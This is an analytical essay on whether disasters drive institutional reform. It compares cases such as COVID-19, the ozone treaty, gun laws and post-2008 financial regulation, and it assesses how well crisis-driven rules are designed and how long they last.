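COVID-19 is the hardest case for the idea that a bad enough disaster will bring reform. By official counts it killed more than seven million people, and it disrupted daily life almost everywhere. According to DeLeo and colleagues, it dominated the news and the work of Congress in 2020 more than any other outbreak in the previous 25 years. They examined the 11 federal laws the United States enacted in response between March and August of that year. The laws paid for things like unemployment benefits, business loans, testing and treatment, but none tried to change institutions to prevent another pandemic. Laws passed during an emergency may be an unfair test, but Congress has had time to work on prevention since.

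Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without the United States. The agreement will legally bind countries that join it, but no country can join yet because governments have not finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. Once the annex is ready, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

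The dispute is about who must contribute and who benefits. Drug companies and laboratories need samples and genetic data quickly to make vaccines. African countries insist that sharing these and receiving a share of the vaccines are "two inseparable pillars", as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Under their proposal, countries or regions would keep control of the data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a contract to share benefits before using it. Many poorer countries waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines, and samples are one of the few things they have to bargain with. The deadlock looks more like a war of attrition than a result of ideological polarisation, which the European Union's negotiator blamed, according to Cullinan (2026) in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*. In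 November 2026, governments said they would try to finish by the assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Some reforms did succeed. DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile* reports that amended International Health Regulations have been in force since September 2025 and that a Pandemic Fund has given over $1.2 billion in grants. But the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concludes that the world is not safer, because the risks have grown faster than the investment. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected poorer countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. Development aid has fallen to its lowest level since 2009.

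National budgets also seem to provide far less for preparation than for relief. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that in July 2026, American health agencies estimated they needed $53.3 billion over three years to prepare for pandemics and other emergencies. At current funding levels they would get $20 billion, or about $6.7 billion a year. The largest relief law of 2020 cost $2 trillion, roughly 300 times that annual amount.

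The two main federal programmes that help states and hospitals prepare awarded almost $900 million in 2024, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), which is less than $3 per American. The White House has again proposed deep cuts to the health agencies, but Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, expects Congress to reject them, as it did the year before. Staff losses and interrupted funding in 2025 and 2026 have already weakened the public health system, according to Trust for America’s Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). The UK government has committed about £1 billion to its new pandemic strategy for the current spending period and left later funding to future reviews.

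The Covid-19 pandemic did great harm, but it led to little prevention, for three reasons. People still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and so about what a reform should prevent. Many also came to see lockdowns and health officials as part of the problem, so politicians who opposed new health powers gained a following they had lacked before 2020. And there was no small group with one simple demand, like the bereaved families of Dunblane.

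### Six conditions

These cases suggest six conditions that might help a disaster change the law:

- Clear cause: people soon agree on what went wrong.
- Someone to blame: a company, official or government is plainly at fault.
- Ready proposal: a workable reform exists before the disaster or soon after it.
- Existing body: some institution has the authority and expertise to act.
- Organised constituency: a lasting group, including a group of experts, demands the reform.
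- Weak opposition: those who would lose from the reform cannot block it.

In the table, 1 means a condition held, ½ that it partly held and 0 that it did not. The scores are rough judgements, and other people would score some conditions differently.

| Disaster and place of decision | Clear cause | Someone to blame | Ready proposal | Existing body | Organised constituency | Weak opposition | Total | Result |
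|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, US | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 5 | Stricter rules, industry inspections |
| Chernobyl, IAEA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 5½ | Two binding treaties |
| Fukushima, IAEA | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3½ | Voluntary plan |
| Fukushima, Japan | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 4 | New regulator and standards |
| Fukushima, Germany | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 5 | End of nuclear power |
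| *Exxon Valdez*, Congress | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 5½ | Oil Pollution Act |
| Deepwater Horizon, Congress | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4½ | No safety law |
| Dunblane, UK | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Handgun ban |
| Port Arthur, Australia | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 4½ | National gun restrictions |
| Sandy Hook, Congress | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 3½ | No law |
| San Fernando earthquake, California | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4½ | Building restrictions |
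| Typical hurricane, US | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 3 | Mostly relief |
| COVID-19, WHO | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 3 | Agreement not yet in force |

The disasters that led to substantial reform mostly have higher total scores, but Deepwater Horizon scores as high as Port Arthur and higher than Fukushima in Japan. Every case had an existing body at least partly in place, so this factor cannot explain why the results differ, though it may explain why the Chernobyl treaties came so quickly. Reform does not seem to require someone to blame, since nobody is responsible for an earthquake.

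Weak opposition separates the cases best. Strong opponents were present in four of the five cases that led to little reform and in none of the other eight. But it is easy to call opponents weak once they have lost. Before Port Arthur, Australian gun owners looked strong enough to stop a national law, and they had helped stop one for years. Rodrik made the same complaint about economists who call a crisis severe only after reform has followed. The conditions also affect one another. The cause of Sandy Hook gets only ½ because Americans disagreed over whether to blame guns, mental illness or poor school security, and strong opponents of gun control helped keep that disagreement going.

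Chance is a problem too. Take just the two oil spills, Dunblane and Sandy Hook, of which two led to a major law and two did not. Suppose a condition has nothing to do with reform and is present in each case with a probability of 50%. The probability that it is present in both successes and absent from both failures is (½)⁴, or 1 in 16. With six such conditions, the probability that at least one fits perfectly by luck is

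1 − (15/16)⁶ ≈ 32%

More cases make a perfect fit less likely, but these thirteen are not independent. Three are responses to the same accident, and the Chernobyl treaties built on work the IAEA had done after Three Mile Island. The disasters are also famous, and ones that people soon forgot might show a different pattern.

The study of state gun laws avoids several of these problems. Anyone can check which party controls a legislature before a shooting happens, and with 169 shootings, the results are less likely to be due to chance. There have been too few reactor meltdowns for a similar study.

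## Can a society reform without a disaster?

All thirteen decisions compared above followed a disaster, so they cannot show whether a disaster was necessary. Testing that requires looking at reforms that came before serious harm. The best-known possible example is the treaty that protects the ozone layer, a region high in the atmosphere where ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments signed it in 1987, when nobody had shown that ozone loss had injured anyone.

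### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are not flammable or poisonous, and by the 1970s companies were putting them in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. They would drift up intact to the ozone layer, where radiation would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could then destroy many ozone molecules, because the reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged.

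DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, asked the US government to wait two or three years for more research. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that consumers did not wait. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Oregon banned them in aerosols, and federal agencies banned most of the remaining aerosol uses in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because a pump or another gas could do the same job.

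The campaign then lost momentum. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules to other uses, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone. By 1983 the academy had cut its estimate to between 2% and 4%. Public interest had already faded, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was falling each spring to about 40% below its 1960s level. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that satellites had missed it because their software rejected readings so far below the expected range. Chlorine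 over Antarctica had no visible effect until it reached about three times its natural level, when the ozone collapsed.

In September 1986 DuPont changed its position and came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. In June two of its staff had begun a study which concluded that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer under almost any assumption. Company officials also expected strict American rules if there was no treaty, and those rules would have spared their European rivals. CFCs were not very profitable any more, because the aerosol bans had left American producers with too many factories. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies could make them, but customers would not pay that price while CFCs were freely available. Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's decision the critical moment in the controversy.

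In the spring of 1987, President Reagan's cabinet was still divided over cutting CFCs. In May, his Council of Economic Advisers estimated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20% would avoid 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that a further 30% cut would avoid 78,700 more. It put the benefits of the first step at about 100 times the costs. The council counted predicted deaths, whereas American aviation regulators usually justify a new rule by pointing to past ones. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) includes the analysis, along with records showing that officials feared a court would otherwise order cuts in the United States alone. Reagan overruled the opponents of the cuts in June.

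In September 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Six months later, an international panel reported that ozone had already thinned over North America, Europe and Asia, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. The losers from a reform often receive no such payments.

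### Was the ozone hole a crisis?

Benedick told the Senate that the protocol was preventive action, "not a response to harmful developments or events." During the talks, he said, most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. Measurements over populated areas showed no clear loss of ozone, and the ultraviolet light reaching the ground seemed to have decreased.

Maxwell and Briscoe think the ozone hole mattered a great deal, as "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". A hole frightened people as a declining trend could not. In 1986 an environmental campaigner warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". Benedick's account and theirs can both be right, since his is about harm and theirs is about politics. But Benedick had some reason to credit the diplomats and scientists he had worked with.

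The ozone hole had not done great harm to anyone, so it was not a disaster. It was more like a deterioration that people discovered suddenly, as readers of *The Jungle* discovered the state of the meat industry. Whether it was a crisis depends on how many people saw it as urgent, and opinions differed. A DuPont spokesman quoted in *This Day in History* said in 1986 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem".

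So the protocol refutes the claim that reform needs a disaster, but it is a doubtful counterexample to the claim that reform needs a crisis. The earlier steps are clearer evidence. Oregon, the federal agencies and the signatories of the Vienna Convention all acted on a theory, before anyone knew about the ozone hole. However, they banned only the easiest uses or promised only research.

Some limit on CFCs might have come without the ozone hole. An environmental group sued the EPA in 1984 to make it act, and the Vienna signatories had already planned further talks. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But without the hole, a treaty would probably have come later or been weaker. Governments agreed to a full phase-out only after they had evidence of damage over their own countries.

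### Five smaller cases

The American aviation industry asked Congress to regulate it. In the early 1920s anyone could fly a plane without a licence, and crashes by travelling stunt pilots frightened off passengers, insurers and investors. Manufacturers and operators thought they could not build a business without federal safety standards. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots and inspect aircraft. The Act followed fatal crashes but came before the United States had many airline passengers to protect.

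The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon before any country had put either there. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might. Neither gave up much, since missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit. The treaty did not restrict those missiles, even though they pass through space.

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for experiments they judged riskier. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. Nobody was known to have fallen ill from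 the experiments. The scientists worried about dangerous microbes, but lawyers at the meeting had also warned them about lawsuits, and many expected politicians to impose harsher rules if they did nothing.

Balleisen and colleagues give the American acid rain programme of 1990 as an example of reform without a crisis event. It ended a decade of deadlock. Midwestern power stations burned high-sulphur coal, and the pollution fell as acid rain on the north-eastern states and Canada. George H. W. Bush had promised action in his 1988 campaign. In 1989 a senator from Maine replaced one from West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. The programme let power companies trade permits to pollute, which made the cuts cheaper. National sulphur dioxide emissions had been falling since the early 1970s, so the reform did not come when pollution was at its worst.

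In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale. The Red Cross and Sweden had campaigned for a ban for years, and the United States dropped its opposition shortly before the agreement. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs.

In most of these cases, the people who could have blocked the reform had little to lose from it, and some expected to gain, so there was no long war of attrition for a crisis to end. Acid rain is the exception. An election and a cheaper design made that reform possible, as a crisis might otherwise have done. Maxwell and Briscoe expected climate change to be much harder than ozone because the costs of preventing it would fall heavily on a few industries. We chose these cases because no disaster came first, so we can't use them to estimate how often early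 reform succeeds.

### Change without a sudden break

A reform can also be so gradual that it has no obvious date. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen criticize scholars for paying too much attention to outside shocks. They argue that small changes can add up to a transformation, because people constantly fight over what existing rules mean and who will enforce them.

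One theory distinguishes four types of institutional change. It predicts which type will occur from whether defenders of the old rules can block change and how much room those rules leave for interpretation.

| Type | What happens | Example | Can defenders block change? | Room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Markets overtaking state control in China | Weakly | Little |
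| Layering | People add new rules to old ones | Voluntary pensions alongside public ones in Europe | Strongly | Little |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while conditions change | Japan's electoral districts, as voters moved to the cities | Strongly | Much |
| Conversion | People use old rules for new purposes | The YMCA's shift from religion to community work | Weakly | Much |

Their opening example is the British House of Lords, a chamber of aristocrats that the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. Parliament instead reduced its powers in 1911, allowed members appointed for life in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the 1990s. By 2006 the chamber had become a notable defender of civil liberties.

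This example supports them less than it first appears to. The Lords rejected the government's budget in 1909, and they accepted the 1911 act only after two general elections and a threat to create hundreds of new peers. Of the three steps, only the most important followed a political crisis, and that crisis was not a disaster.

Drift is not a reform in the sense used here, because nobody changes the rules, although politicians may deliberately let it happen. Conversion can be a reform. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of the commission that Congress set up in 1964 to stop discrimination at work. Congress deliberately made it weak, but the commission's officials and civil rights groups took cases to court, and judges read the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest of its kind in the world. As after Three Mile Island, a count of new statutes would miss most of that change.

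Whether change looks gradual or sudden depends partly on what a researcher chooses to count, so the two are less opposed than they sound. The practical difference is speed. Reforming the House of Lords took most of a century, which does little harm when the problem is an outdated chamber but could be far too slow when a chemical is destroying the ozone layer.

### Is there always an earlier crisis?

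Someone who believes that reform needs a crisis can reply that each of these reforms rests on an earlier crisis somewhere else. It is easy to find candidates:

| Reform | An earlier event that a defender could cite |
|---|---|
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | The crash of the navy airship *Shenandoah*, 1925 |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | The Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Asilomar meeting, 1975 | The bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 |
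| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| Acid rain programme, 1990 | The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War |

Some of these links are real. After the *Shenandoah* crash, President Coolidge appointed a board on aviation policy, which recommended that the Commerce Department regulate civil flying. But Congress had been considering such laws for years, and the loss of a military airship gave little reason to license commercial pilots. The Cuban missile crisis probably made both superpowers more willing to sign arms agreements. By contrast, an oil spill in Alaska has no bearing on sulphur emissions from power stations in Ohio.

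The reply becomes empty when any disaster, anywhere, at any earlier time will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has two famous disasters a year, at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the five years before any given date is

1 − e^(−2 × 5) ≈ 99.995%

If any disaster counts, almost every reform follows one, but so does almost every unrelated event. If only disasters involving the same danger count, and one happens every 20 years on average, the chance of one in any two-year period is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, so finding one in the two years before most reforms would need explaining. To make the claim that reform requires a disaster testable, its defenders must specify in advance which events count and how recent they must be. They should also have some evidence that the reformers acted because of the event.

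A narrower and more reasonable version of the reply is that people may take a warning seriously because they remember a different danger that others ignored. That could well be true of Asilomar, where the biologists knew how physicists had felt about the atomic bomb. But it means that a society can learn from one kind of disaster to prevent another, without having to suffer each kind first.

### Why historians undercount prevention

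The EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol will have prevented about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, but this figure comes from modelling a world without the treaty, and nobody can identify the individuals it saved. The ozone hole is also a poor guide to the treaty's effect from one year to the next. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade, but long-term recovery* (2026). NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole, attributes its size in 2026 to that year's weather and says the long-term recovery is on track.

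When a country prevents a disaster, people can sometimes see what it avoided by looking at a country that did not act. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, and she became famous because the drug had injured thousands of babies elsewhere. If every country had refused it, hardly anyone would remember her decision. The whole world shares one ozone layer, so no such comparison is possible for efforts to protect it.

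Successful precautions can also make a danger look imaginary. After Asilomar, years passed without an accident, the National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines, and some scientists decided that they had worried about nothing. They may have been right, since the record would look the same whether the precautions had worked or had never been needed.

Forgetting can greatly distort the history of reform. Suppose there have been 50 reforms, 20 after a disaster and 30 before any disaster. If people remember 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will remember 18 reforms that followed a disaster and three that didn't. It will seem to them that about 86% of reforms followed a disaster, when only 40% did.

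This doesn't prove that successful prevention is common, since some early reforms guard against dangers that would never have done any harm. A fairer count would list the dangers experts had identified by a certain date and follow all of them. Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, use such a list, of nine natural processes that keep the planet stable. They consider the ozone layer the only one that people have endangered and then started to restore.

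## Are reforms made after a crisis well designed, and do they last?

Legislators who act after a crash or a mass poisoning may have only weeks to write a law, whereas the negotiators of the ozone treaty had years. Critics say this haste produces bad laws. Some of these critics complain that emergency measures stay in force for decades, while others complain that industry dismantles the useful ones before the next crisis.

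### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments take new powers in an emergency and give up most but not all of them afterwards, so each emergency leaves government larger than before. He called this the ratchet effect, after a tool that turns in only one direction.

In an article for Econlib, Higgs draws most of his evidence from the two world wars and the Great Depression. During both wars, governments fixed prices and rents, rationed goods, took over industries and raised taxes. Most of these measures ended with the fighting, but New York City kept its rent controls from the Second World War. The Depression left the United States with Social Security and a regulator for the stock market. Higgs thinks these years also changed people's beliefs. Many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had accepted it by 1946, when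 Congress committed the federal government to managing the economy.

His article also gives government spending as a percentage of national output:

| | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 32.4 |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 | 64.1 |

Britain fits the ratchet theory well, since government spending doubled between 1913 and 1920 and stayed high. Sweden doesn't fit it, because it stayed out of both world wars and its spending grew most between 1960 and 1980, when it was peaceful and rich. Higgs accepts that government was also growing for other reasons, such as industrialisation and wider voting rights, so the wars may have brought forward some spending that was coming anyway. Tests on American federal spending since 1800, which allow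 for war-related costs, support a ratchet after the First World War and the Depression but not after the Civil War or the Second World War.

Higgs wrote in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that conventional economic research cannot capture essential parts of the ratchet effect. He has a point, because a court ruling or a change of belief will not appear in a budget. But this also makes his theory harder to check. Anyone can check the number of federal employees, which according to the Independent Institute rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. The country's population more than doubled over the same period, so the federal workforce shrank relative to the population.

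Even where the ratchet is real, it isn't necessarily bad. Someone who values Social Security would describe the same history as a crisis that produced a lasting reform.

### Old proposals and new crises

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after its accounting fraud came to light, and the telecoms company WorldCom followed in July 2002. The share of Americans with confidence in big business fell from 28% to 20% in a year. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy, a few months before an election.

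*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) compared four of the act's rules with the research available on them. One rule allowed only independent directors on the committee that oversees a company's accounts. Ten of 16 studies found that full independence made no difference to a company's performance or the honesty of its accounts. Another rule banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, for fear that the fees made them lenient. Nineteen of 25 studies did not support this fear, and three of those 19 found that consulting was associated with better audits. The Senate added a third rule, a ban on company loans to executives, without debate.

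Romano calls several of these rules "recycled ideas". The head of the stock market regulator had tried for years to stop auditors from selling consulting, and had settled for a weaker rule in 2000. Milton Friedman wanted reformers to keep proposals ready for a crisis. But a proposal may be available because it has already failed to persuade people who had time to examine it.

Romano's count of studies is weaker evidence than it looks. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and the rules were meant to prevent rare, enormous frauds, which hardly affect the average company's accounts. She also did not assess other parts of the act, such as the new board that oversees auditors. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, replied that the act seemed to have improved how companies were run, though nobody yet had the data to tell whether the benefits of some provisions exceeded their costs.

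Naomi Klein, a Canadian journalist, made a similar charge from the left in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007). She argued that governments and companies use the confusion after a coup, war or disaster to impose free-market programmes that voters would otherwise reject. One of her examples was Chile, where the dictatorship that took power in 1973 relied on economists trained at Friedman's university. Another was New Orleans. A few months after Hurricane Katrina, Friedman wrote that the ruined schools were a tragedy but also an opportunity. Louisiana took over most of them and gradually handed them to independent operators, and the local school board dismissed about 7,500 employees.

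Klein's cases are real but not typical. Gokmen and colleagues found that after a financial crisis, democracies did not usually liberalise and autocracies moved away from liberalisation. Orkun Saka and colleagues, writing for LSE, studied 94 countries between 1973 and 2015 and similarly found that banking, currency and debt crises all led governments to tighten control over finance.

An imposed reform can also work. The economist Douglas Harris found that test scores and graduation rates in New Orleans rose substantially after the school reforms. These gains do not address Klein's complaint that residents, many of whom were still living elsewhere, had little say in the reforms.

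### The case for acting while people are alarmed

The law professor John Coffee agrees with Romano that laws on financial markets tend to follow crashes, but he thinks they can pass only then. His paper *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) applies Mancur Olson's account of organised groups to finance. Banks usually get the policies they want because they are few and rich, while investors are numerous and scattered. After a crash, an ambitious politician can gain by organising the investors, and a law passes. Once public attention moves on, regulators write the detailed rules cautiously and enforce them weakly, and Congress eventually repeals some of them. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

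If he is right, a legislature that waits for a calmer moment will pass no law. He admits that hurried laws have flaws, but says that industry soon gets them removed. For example, an audit required under Sarbanes-Oxley cost small companies too much. Regulators relaxed it in 2006, and Congress exempted many newer companies in 2012.

Romano and Coffee may both exaggerate how regular the pattern is. Romano herself points out that the stock market crash of October 1987, then the largest one-day fall in history, led to no significant increase in regulation. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major American financial laws passed between 1913 and 2020 and finds no consistent pattern of response to crises.

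Wilson and Fuchs use environmental law to make a broader case for acting on alarm. They argue that public pressure overcomes partisan resistance and cuts short a search for scientific certainty that could go on forever. Opponents of a rule can always ask for another study, as DuPont did over CFCs. Wilson and Fuchs count the Superfund programme and the Oil Pollution Act among the valuable results. However, legislators who are too hurried to listen to bad objections will also miss good ones. The argument works best for laws like the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress had already debated at length.

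### The rules made after 2008

In the years before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could not repay them, and banks around the world bought securities based on those loans. The banks also had too little capital, which is funding from a bank's owners rather than from depositors and lenders. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 3 cannot repay everyone if its assets lose 4% of their value. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and governments rescued many other banks.

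Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required tighter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets, including tests of whether each bank would survive a severe recession (stress tests). Its Volcker rule barred banks from trading securities for their own profit. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other loans. Internationally, regulators agreed on Basel III, which requires banks to have more capital and enough cash to survive a run. It also set a leverage ratio, a minimum ratio of capital to assets that applies however safe the assets seem.

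Romano's *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* criticises Congress for again choosing ready-made solutions and leaving the difficult details to regulators. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a consumer bureau in 2007, for example, before the crash. According to Davis (2015), the law professor Stephen Bainbridge also objected that the Dodd-Frank Act's rules on how companies are run had no basis in research. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, concedes that the trading banned by the Volcker rule did not cause the crisis, but defends the rule because the next crash will probably come from somewhere unexpected.

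White (2020), in *International Financial Regulation*, thinks the reforms were too narrow. They help banks survive a crash but do little to stop the build-up of debt that leads to one. Relative to the world economy, debt outside the financial sector was significantly higher in 2019 than in 2008. Tighter rules for banks also encourage borrowers to go to funds and other lenders the rules do not cover.

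Dodd-Frank began to weaken before all of it was in force. Congress had ordered regulators to discourage bonuses that reward bankers for taking dangerous risks. Regulators published proposals in 2011 and 2016, one of which would have made senior executives at the largest banks wait four years for 60% of their bonuses. The banks resisted, and no rule had taken effect when Coffee wrote in 2018.

That year Congress raised the threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thought the old figure was probably too low and the new one perhaps too high. He pointed out that Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before the crisis, would have fallen between the two. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed after depositors tried to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve, in its review, partly blamed the looser rules.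 But the bank had lost money on bonds because interest rates rose, and the Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time mostly used scenarios in which rates fell, so supervisors might have missed the danger even under the stricter rules.

In July 2023 American regulators proposed a final instalment of Basel III that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned hard against it. Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira report in *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation* that by 2026 the United States was moving towards a lighter version and had lowered the leverage ratio for its biggest banks. Not every country has followed. Britain is leaving total capital roughly unchanged, and the European Union is raising requirements for many large banks while trying to simplify its rules. Switzerland wants its largest bank, UBS, to have much more capital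 now that it has taken over the failing Credit Suisse.

Ellis and colleagues also tested whether the complexity of such rules helps. They used a language model to rank changes in bank regulation in 21 countries by how strict and how complicated each was, then tracked banks' estimated capital shortfall in a crisis. Over two years, this shortfall fell by about 22% after changes that made the rules both stricter and more complicated. When changes made the rules stricter but not more complicated, the benefit disappeared within a year, perhaps because banks found simpler rules easier to get around. Lending did not shrink after either kind of change. These preliminary results suggest that at least some of the length of the post-crisis rulebook is useful.

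### Do rules regularly loosen in good times?

In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) compared ten famous booms and crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crash after 2007. In nearly all of them, governments loosened the rules or their enforcement during the boom and tightened them after the crash. Politicians often profited. During the British boom that ended in 1825, members of Parliament invested heavily in the companies they were protecting. Sweden's crisis in the early 1990s was the main exception. The country had freed its banks from many controls, but supervision did not weaken, which Dagher attributes to good government and low corruption.

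Dagher suggests that optimism explains much of the pattern. When nobody can remember a crash, voters and politicians think finance is safe, and rules that restrict lending look like a needless cost. *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (2013) argues that rules should be tightened during booms instead, because tightening them after a crash discourages lending just when the economy needs more of it.

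The ten cases come from a list of history's worst bubbles, so they leave out any boom in which governments loosened the rules and nothing went wrong. Seven of them date from the 1980s or later, when many governments were freeing markets anyway, which makes the pattern less surprising than it first seems. If rules loosen in half of all periods, whether or not there is a boom, the chance of finding loosening in at least nine booms out of ten is about 1%. If they loosen in 80% of periods, the chance is about 38%.

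In January 2018 Dagher wrote that the United States was probably entering a period of deregulation, and four months later Congress raised the threshold for strict bank supervision. This supports his account only weakly, because President Trump had already promised to dismantle Dodd-Frank and deregulation was easy to predict.

Saka and colleagues' larger sample gives better evidence that the tightening fades. After a banking crisis, countries caught up with those that had not had one, and the difference had almost gone within five or six years. Part of this fading was presumably intended, since a government that takes over a failing bank usually plans to sell it again. This is also an average, and laws vary greatly in how long they last. After the South Sea Bubble, Parliament's ban on forming companies without its approval lasted about a century, and the main American laws of the 1930s went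 largely unchanged for fifty years.

### What did the 1962 drug rules cost?

A law that lasts can do harm for a long time. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much patients had lost from the 1962 requirement that companies prove new drugs work. Companies introduced about 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Based on the size of the market, Peltzman estimated that the earlier rate would have continued without the law. He also concluded that few of the earlier drugs were useless, reasoning that doctors would have stopped prescribing any that were. By his estimate, the law hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

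Critics noticed that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened without the American law, the law cut the number by a further half, which is a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

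Peltzman's claim that useless drugs were rare has held up less well. The 1962 law also required the FDA to check whether drugs approved since 1938 worked. By 1984 the agency had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for decades, though Peltzman assumed they would learn from experience which drugs didn't work.

The law therefore probably kept some useful drugs from patients, along with many useless ones. The net effect is hard to calculate because the people harmed by the lack of a drug are as hard to identify as the people saved by the ozone treaty. That may also be why the law has met so little public opposition.

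### What makes a reform last?

The reforms below all followed a crisis or a series of disasters. They are hand-picked, so they can suggest explanations but not prove them.

| Reform | What happened to it | Organised groups with a reason to defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance of bank deposits, 1933 | Still in force | Small banks, depositors |
| Separation of ordinary banking from dealing in securities, 1933 | Loosened in the 1980s, repealed in 1999 | Securities firms, until they wanted to merge with banks |
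| Proof that drugs work, 1962 | Still in force | Doctors, makers of approved drugs |
| Federal ban on assault weapons, 1994 | Expired in 2004 | Gun-control groups, much smaller than their opponents |
| Strict supervision of banks above $50 billion, 2010 | Threshold raised in 2018 | Almost none |
| Limits on bankers' bonuses, 2010 | No rule in force by 2018 | Almost none |

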